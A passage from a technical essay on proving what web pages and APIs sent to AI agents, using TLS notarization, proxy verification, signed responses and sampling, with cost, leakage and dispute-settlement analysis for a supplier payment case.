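When a provider runs the web tools itself, the operator never connects to the supplier's site, so it has no page session to notarize. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the operator sees only the call and its result.

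With the search tool described in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the operator receives each page's address, title and age, but the page text is encrypted. The operator can read at most 150 characters of each passage the model cites. To continue the conversation, the operator must return the encrypted text, which the API decrypts into the model's context. The operator can't alter this text because the API rejects modified versions. However, a notarized copy of the exchange would show the customer only that Anthropic had supplied text the customer couldn't read.

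Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that returns readable text and the time of retrieval. Notarizing that exchange would prove what Anthropic reported about the page, including the time. The tool may return a stored copy, and it didn't run JavaScript as of mid-2026.

Newer versions of both tools let the model write code that filters results before they enter its context, so the operator may receive a full page when the model read only a few lines of it. The operator can also ask the search tool to leave the unfiltered results out of the response. An operator that wants a better record can turn filtering off.

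OpenAI's *Web search* reports whether the model searched, opened a page or looked for text within one, and lists the addresses it cited. AWS's *Web Search* by default answers from Amazon's own index and stored pages. In that case, there may have been no contact with the supplier's server during the run for a witness to observe.

Only the provider or the website can supply the missing evidence. The provider could notarize its own requests to websites, as in the zkAgent design by Wang and colleagues. The website could sign its responses, which would help if the provider passed on the signed response along with the extracted text. For important facts such as bank details, an operator can require the agent to fetch the page with the operator's own tool and notarize that session.

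The problem grows when another company also chooses the passages. Hua and Xiao propose a network that would store websites' content and answer agents' queries with short passages instead of pages. They note that such a passage is "byte-identical to nothing the origin published", so a faulty or dishonest server could omit passages or insert its own. Clients would need proof that the source text came from the site, that the passage was part of it, that the search returned the best matches, and that the index left out no participating site. According to Hua and Xiao, one form of verifiable search takes 0.8 to 2 seconds per query for the search alone.

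### What the operator can still leave out or reuse

Suppose the supplier's page was correct, but the agent also read a forged notice containing the number 9026 on another site. The operator could show a proof of the supplier's page and omit the notice. A customer who sees the full request to the model can find the notice there, as a tool result with no matching page proof, and reject the run.

This doesn't reveal runs that the operator never shows, and few services issue receipts that would reveal them. A manufacturer could limit the problem by numbering each invoice, requiring the agent to include the number in its requests, and accepting only one run per number. The operator could still learn which instructions produce the answer it wants by making practice runs without the number.

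An operator can also reuse an old page. If the supplier changed its account on 1 November, the operator could paste October's page into a November request and attach October's attestation. The texts would match, but the customer could catch this by comparing the notary's timestamps and requiring that the page session took place no more than, say, 15 minutes before the call to the model. A stricter limit would reject honest runs that used Claude Code's stored pages.

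### Pages that differ, and pages that are wrong

A server can vary a page by the visitor's country, login or network address, and about 19 percent of the web addresses in Hua and Xiao's sample blocked automated visitors. Anthropic's search tool also accepts the user's location, which affects the results. An attestation proves only what the server sent in one session, so the supplier could truthfully say that everyone else saw 4471.

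If the supplier's site showed logged-in customers bank details from an editable profile, a dishonest operator could enter 9026 in the profile and notarize the page. The customer should therefore check whether the request contained a login cookie, although the cookie's value can stay hidden. An independent visit soon afterwards would help show whether the public page had the same number, but the site could have changed by then.

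The server may also send a false number to everyone. EthSystems' *zk-TLS*, a guide to these methods for institutions, warns that a compromised website produces notarized records that are "technically valid but semantically false". If an intruder replaced 4471 with 9026 on the supplier's page, every proof would succeed and the agent would pay the intruder. The manufacturer could prevent that loss by confirming any change of bank details through another channel, such as a phone number it already has.

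### Settling the supplier dispute

The manufacturer wants to know whether the wrong number came from the supplier's page, the operator's software or the model. The table shows how much each kind of evidence would help.

| Evidence | Shows what the supplier's server sent? | Shows what the model received? | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's log | No | No | Everything |
| Attestation of the page session | Yes, to anyone who trusts the notary | No | Whether the software or the model changed the number |
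| Response signed by the supplier | Yes, without a notary | No | The same, and whether someone misused the supplier's key |
| Attestations of the page session and the call to the model | Yes, to anyone who trusts the notary | Yes, if the request is complete and the provider is honest | Who put a false number on the page |

If the attested page shows 9026, the supplier can deny that its server sent that number only by accusing the notary of lying or losing its key. The supplier could still say that an intruder changed the page. The attestation can't show whether that happened, but the supplier's server logs might. A signature from the server wouldn't settle it either, because a server that signs automatically would probably sign the intruder's version too.

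If the attested page shows 4471, the supplier is right and the operator has a reason to discard the file. The manufacturer's contract should therefore require a proof for every payment and hold the operator responsible when one is missing. The supplier can't clear itself with its own records, just as the ticket company couldn't.

The notarized call to the model shows where the number changed. If the page shows 4471 but the request to the model contains 9026, either the operator's software has a fault or the operator changed the number deliberately. If both contain 4471 and the model's reply orders a payment to 9026, the model made the mistake. The manufacturer might hold the operator responsible in both cases, but the operator learns whether to repair its software or add a check on the model's payments.

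In court, the manufacturer would have to explain why the judge should trust the notary. The judge would probably want to know who ran the notary, whether it had ties to the operator and how it protected its signing key. The HTTP signature standard raises similar issues because it specifies how to make and check a signature but not its legal weight. The manufacturer and the operator could avoid some of this argument by naming the notary, the conversion program and the time limit in their contract, but the supplier wouldn't be bound by those terms unless it had also agreed to them.

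## Cost and leakage over thousands of requests

The ticket dispute depended on one API response and the supplier dispute on one page. An operator rarely knows in advance which response someone will dispute, so a customer who wants to be sure of having the evidence needs a proof for every request the agent makes.

### A budget for 500 requests a day

Suppose an agent makes 500 requests a day, each in its own TLS session. Every request is 1 KB and every response 2 KB, and the operator hides one byte in each direction. The sessions run one after another without failures, and the operator doesn't notarize its calls to the model. The software runs natively on a fast desktop machine. Except for the number of requests, these are the conditions of TLSNotary's May 2026 tests, so multiplying its session times by 500 gives the total time per day.

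| Time per day | Cable | Mobile 5G | Fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC mode | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 27 min | 30 min |
| Proxy mode | 13 min | 13 min | 8 min |

In MPC mode the operator also uploads about 30 MB of garbled circuits per session, or 15 GB a day. That is about 10,000 times the 1.5 MB of requests and responses that the circuits help to prove. A thousand such agents would upload 15 TB a day. Their notaries would together receive an average of 1.4 gigabits per second over 24 hours, or about 4 gigabits per second if all the agents worked the same eight hours.

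An agent that compares ten fares can open ten sessions at once and wait for the network's round trips once instead of ten times. However, the ten uploads share one connection. On the cable connection, each upload takes 12 seconds, so 500 sessions need at least 100 minutes, compared with 121 minutes when they run one after another. On fibre, they need at least 20 minutes, compared with 30.

The operator can also upload while the agent is busy with something else. Grigor and colleagues did this by preparing each session while the model answered the previous request. This shortens the wait, but the operator must still upload 15 GB and the notary must still process it. A 20 Mbps connection used continuously for these uploads could support 14 such agents.

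Sending several requests through one session saves much less data when each request depends on the previous response. By TLSNotary's formula, a session uploads about 25 MB plus 10 MB for each KB sent. Ten 1 KB requests would therefore take about 350 MB in separate sessions and 125 MB in a shared one. But if the agent has to read each response before writing the next request, the two parties must jointly decrypt nine of the ten responses. At roughly 10 MB per KB, that adds 180 MB if each response is 2 KB, which removes most of the 225 MB saving.

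### Calls to the model cost more than calls to websites

By the same formula, sending a kilobyte in MPC mode takes about 250 times as much upload as receiving one, so upload grows quickly with request length. An agent's longest requests usually go to its model, because each one repeats the whole conversation so far.

The requests in each 32-round conversation that Grigor and colleagues tested total about 760 KB. By TLSNotary's formula, notarizing one conversation would take about 8.4 GB of upload. If each of the agent's 500 lookups took up one round, notarizing the model calls would add about 130 GB a day to the 15 GB for the websites. This estimate is rough because the formula was a forecast for software that TLSNotary planned to release in 2025. Even so, a customer who wants to compare each page with the text the model received should expect notarizing the model calls to take most of the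 data.

Proxy mode would avoid this upload, and the model's provider is a server whose name the operator may not need to hide.

### Real pages are larger than the benchmarks

The 2 KB response in the budget is small even for an API, since TLSNotary treats about 10 KB as typical. TLSNotary's tests at 100 Mbps suggest that the extra 8 KB would add about a fifth of a second per session in either mode, or around two minutes over 500 requests.

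Web pages differ much more from the benchmarks. HTTP Archive's *Page Weight*, based on a survey of millions of sites in July 2025, gives a median of about 2 MB for a desktop page other than a home page. Most of that is images and scripts, and only about 22 KB is HTML. *HTML size (kB)* (2026), which covers about 95,000 sites in the first quarter of 2026, gives the same median for HTML. A quarter of those sites exceeded 42 KB, and the heaviest 1 percent exceeded 273 KB.

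These figures count bytes in transit, and most sites compress what they send. TLSNotary's software asks servers not to compress their responses, which can make them much larger. HTTP Archive reports, for example, that Amazon's British site sends 423 KB of compressed scripts that expand to 1,721 KB. If HTML expands by a similar factor, the median page would be about 90 KB uncompressed. The pages in Hua and Xiao's pipeline were about 150 KB each.

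Notaries also limit how much data a session can carry. The public notary that Grigor and colleagues tried accepted up to 4 KB from the client and 16 KB from the server, while their own accepted up to 64 KB in each direction. A 10 KB API response fits within both limits. The median page's HTML exceeds the public notary's limit even when compressed, and uncompressed it would probably exceed 64 KB too. Long cookies in a logged-in session could exceed the 4 KB limit on requests. Raising the limits would lengthen the preparation in MPC mode.

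A rendered page takes about 70 requests, so an operator who ran a separate MPC session for each would upload more than 2 GB to prove one page. Proving only the response that contains the disputed fact would take far less data, provided the agent's software can identify that response.

Full disclosure removes most of the extra time a long response takes. On TLSNotary's simulated cable connection, hiding one byte of a 51 KB response added about 3 seconds in either mode. For 500 such responses a day, revealing everything would reduce the total time from 38 minutes to 13 in proxy mode, and from 2 hours 25 minutes to 2 hours 1 minute in MPC mode. The tests stopped at 51 KB, so the times for larger pages are less certain.

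This saving applies to public pages and price lists, but it applies to a page that greets the customer by name only if the verifier may see the name.

### Why an operator can cheat a sample

In MPC mode, having a notary witness only 25 of the 500 requests to save money doesn't protect a customer against a dishonest operator. The notary has to join before the session opens and run the joint computation with the operator's software, so the operator knows which requests are witnessed. It can record those 25 truthfully and invent the other 475 responses.

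Choosing the 25 at random doesn't help, because the operator learns the choice before it has to decide whether to lie. The sample would still show how often an honest operator's software makes mistakes.

The notary could instead take part in all 500 sessions and ask for proofs of 25 afterwards. That saves very little, because on the cable connection the preparation takes about 13 seconds and the proof about 0.3 seconds.

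Proxy mode offers a better opportunity, because a verifier that forwards the traffic can record every session cheaply and the operator proves its content later. TLSNotary's announcement of proxy mode describes a proof after each session. The following scheme, which asks for only some of the proofs, is an inference from how that mode works:

1. The verifier forwards all 500 sessions and stores the encrypted traffic. The operator keeps the master secret of each session.
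2. At the end of the day, the operator commits to its complete log by sending a hash. Each entry in the log refers to one recorded session.
3. The verifier picks 25 sessions at random and tells the operator which ones.
4. For each of them, the operator opens the log entry and proves that the recorded traffic decrypts to the same text. The customer treats a missing proof as a false entry.

The operator must commit to the log before it learns which 25 of the 500 sessions it has to prove. Otherwise it could write truthful entries for those 25 and false ones for the rest. The verifier stores about 1.5 MB of requests and responses a day, plus the handshakes. If a complete proxy session takes 1.6 seconds, proving 25 of them takes at most 40 seconds, compared with 13 minutes for all 500.

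If *k* of *N* log entries are false and the verifier checks *s* of them, the probability of finding at least one false entry is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all the checked entries are true. For 500 requests and 25 checks:

| False entries in one day | Chance of finding at least one |
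|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent |
| 5 | 23 percent |
| 50 | 93 percent |

Sampling therefore works well against an operator that cheats often, but badly against a single valuable lie. An operator that falsified one entry every day would have a 79 percent chance of getting caught within 30 days. But if the ticket operator could gain 270 dollars from one false fare, the contract would need a penalty of more than 5,400 dollars to make the lie unprofitable at a 5 percent risk of getting caught. A better rule would require a proof for every response that led to a payment and sample only the others.

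The documentation for ZKP2P, a payment service, describes a related idea called "optimistic notarization", in which the project expected 99 percent of cases never to reach arbitration. A seller knows whether the money arrived and can object if it didn't. But a customer whose agent reads 500 web pages a day usually has no reason to suspect any particular one, so random checks have to replace objections.

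The scheme doesn't stop the operator from sending a request around the verifier, acting on the answer and leaving the request out of the log. The customer can reject any log entry with no recorded session but can't detect a request missing from both the log and the recordings. The operator must also store 500 master secrets a day until the verifier has chosen. A thief who obtained those secrets and the verifier's recordings could read every session, including the API keys, so the operator should delete the secrets as soon as it no longer needs them. The scheme also depends on nobody tampering with the route between the verifier and the websites, as proxy mode always does.

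### What a witness learns from the pattern

Each party that helps prove a session learns a little about it, and the pattern across 500 sessions a day can reveal much more than any single session.

A notary in MPC mode sees when each session took place and how much data went each way, but not the site's name. Over a month it would learn the agent's working hours, and it might recognise some sites. If a supplier's price list is always 48,213 bytes long, a notary that had downloaded the list could look for that length in its records. An operator can limit what each notary learns by spreading its sessions over several of them. Requiring several notaries to attest to the same fact exposes more, because each of them sees a session for every request. Using three notaries this way would also raise the agent's uploads from 15 GB to 45 GB a day.

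A proxy learns the name of every site, so over time it builds a list of the operator's banks, suppliers and customers and how often the agent contacts each. If a thousand agents used one verifier, about six requests per second would leave from its address, and a site that received many of them might mistake them for a scraper's and block them.

An enclave relay reads all the traffic it carries, so a failure does more damage when the relay handles more requests. One compromised enclave could expose the login details of every agent that used it during the attack.

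Signing a response doesn't reveal the exchange to anyone new, because the site already knows what it sent. Sello's receipts, however, go in a public log that shows which service signed each one and the hash of the agent's token. An outsider can't tell whose token it is, but can see, for example, that the same agent called an airline, a clinic and a bank.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera suggests private information retrieval, which would let owners search the log without revealing what they are looking for, but he warns that it adds significant overhead. The technique wouldn't hide the hashes from someone who reads the whole log. Using a new token for each task would break the chain, but the owner would then have to keep every token to find the receipts later. Receipts for a thousand agents would take up about 234 MB a day, excluding the log's own data, and less than four minutes of processor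 time across all the services.

### What stays readable after the task

Evidence has to be kept after the task ends, so anything it reveals stays exposed. According to TLSNotary, the holder of an attestation can show it to any number of people indefinitely. If the operator forgets to hide a login cookie in one of 500 requests, the customer may have access to the account until the cookie expires, and a leaked API key may never expire. The operator should give the agent short-lived credentials and cancel them when the task ends.

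Details that are harmless in one proof can also become revealing over many. A year of proved fares, each with a route and a date, shows where a person travelled. Proofs of calls to the model reveal even more, because the last request in a conversation contains nearly everything before it. An operator that proves one payment this way may also show the customer an unrelated email that the agent read earlier in the conversation. Starting a fresh conversation before each payment would limit this exposure.

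The operator can reduce the risk by revealing nothing until a dispute arises. It keeps the text and the salts that open the commitments, and the customer keeps only the attestations. When the period for complaints ends, the operator deletes the text and salts, and the attestations can no longer reveal anything. Until then, the customer depends on the operator to keep the files, so the contract should treat a lost file like a failed proof.

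### Matching the method to the request

No method suits every request an agent makes. TLSNotary's FAQ recommends a proxy approach with less overhead for public data, since MPC mode's privacy has little value there. But the importance of a fact can matter more than its secrecy. A supplier's bank details are public, yet a false account number could lead to 8,400 euros being sent to a thief, so MPC mode is worth a few extra seconds for that page.

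The provider of a paid API can identify its customer by the API key, so it has less reason than the owner of a public website to block requests from a proxy's address. The manufacturer can require signed responses in its contract with a business partner, which is easier than persuading an unrelated company to sign. The signature protects the customer only if the partner has no reason to help the operator cheat.

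The times below come from the 1 KB and 2 KB tests, except for the relay and the receipt.

| Request | Suitable method | What the server must do | Who learns what | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public page | Proxy mode with the whole response revealed, or an enclave relay | Nothing, but it may block the verifier's address | The proxy or relay learns the site, the time and the page | 1.0 to 1.6 s by proxy, or up to about 20 percent more than a direct call by relay |
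| Public page behind a large payment | MPC mode with the whole response revealed | Nothing | The notary learns the time and the page, and can often infer the site from it | 3.6 to 14.5 s and about 30 MB of upload |
| Private account | MPC mode with login details and personal data hidden | Nothing | The notary learns times and lengths, and the customer sees the parts revealed | 3.6 to 14.5 s and about 30 MB of upload |
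| Paid API | Proxy mode with the API key hidden, a proof for every response behind a payment and a random sample of the rest | Nothing | The proxy learns which API the agent uses, when and how often | 1.0 to 1.6 s for each proved session, and a detour through the proxy for the others |
| Partner's API | Response signed by the partner, covering the request and the time | Sign every response and publish its key | Nobody new, unless the partner logs receipts publicly | About 0.5 ms of the partner's processor time and 467 bytes for a Sello receipt |
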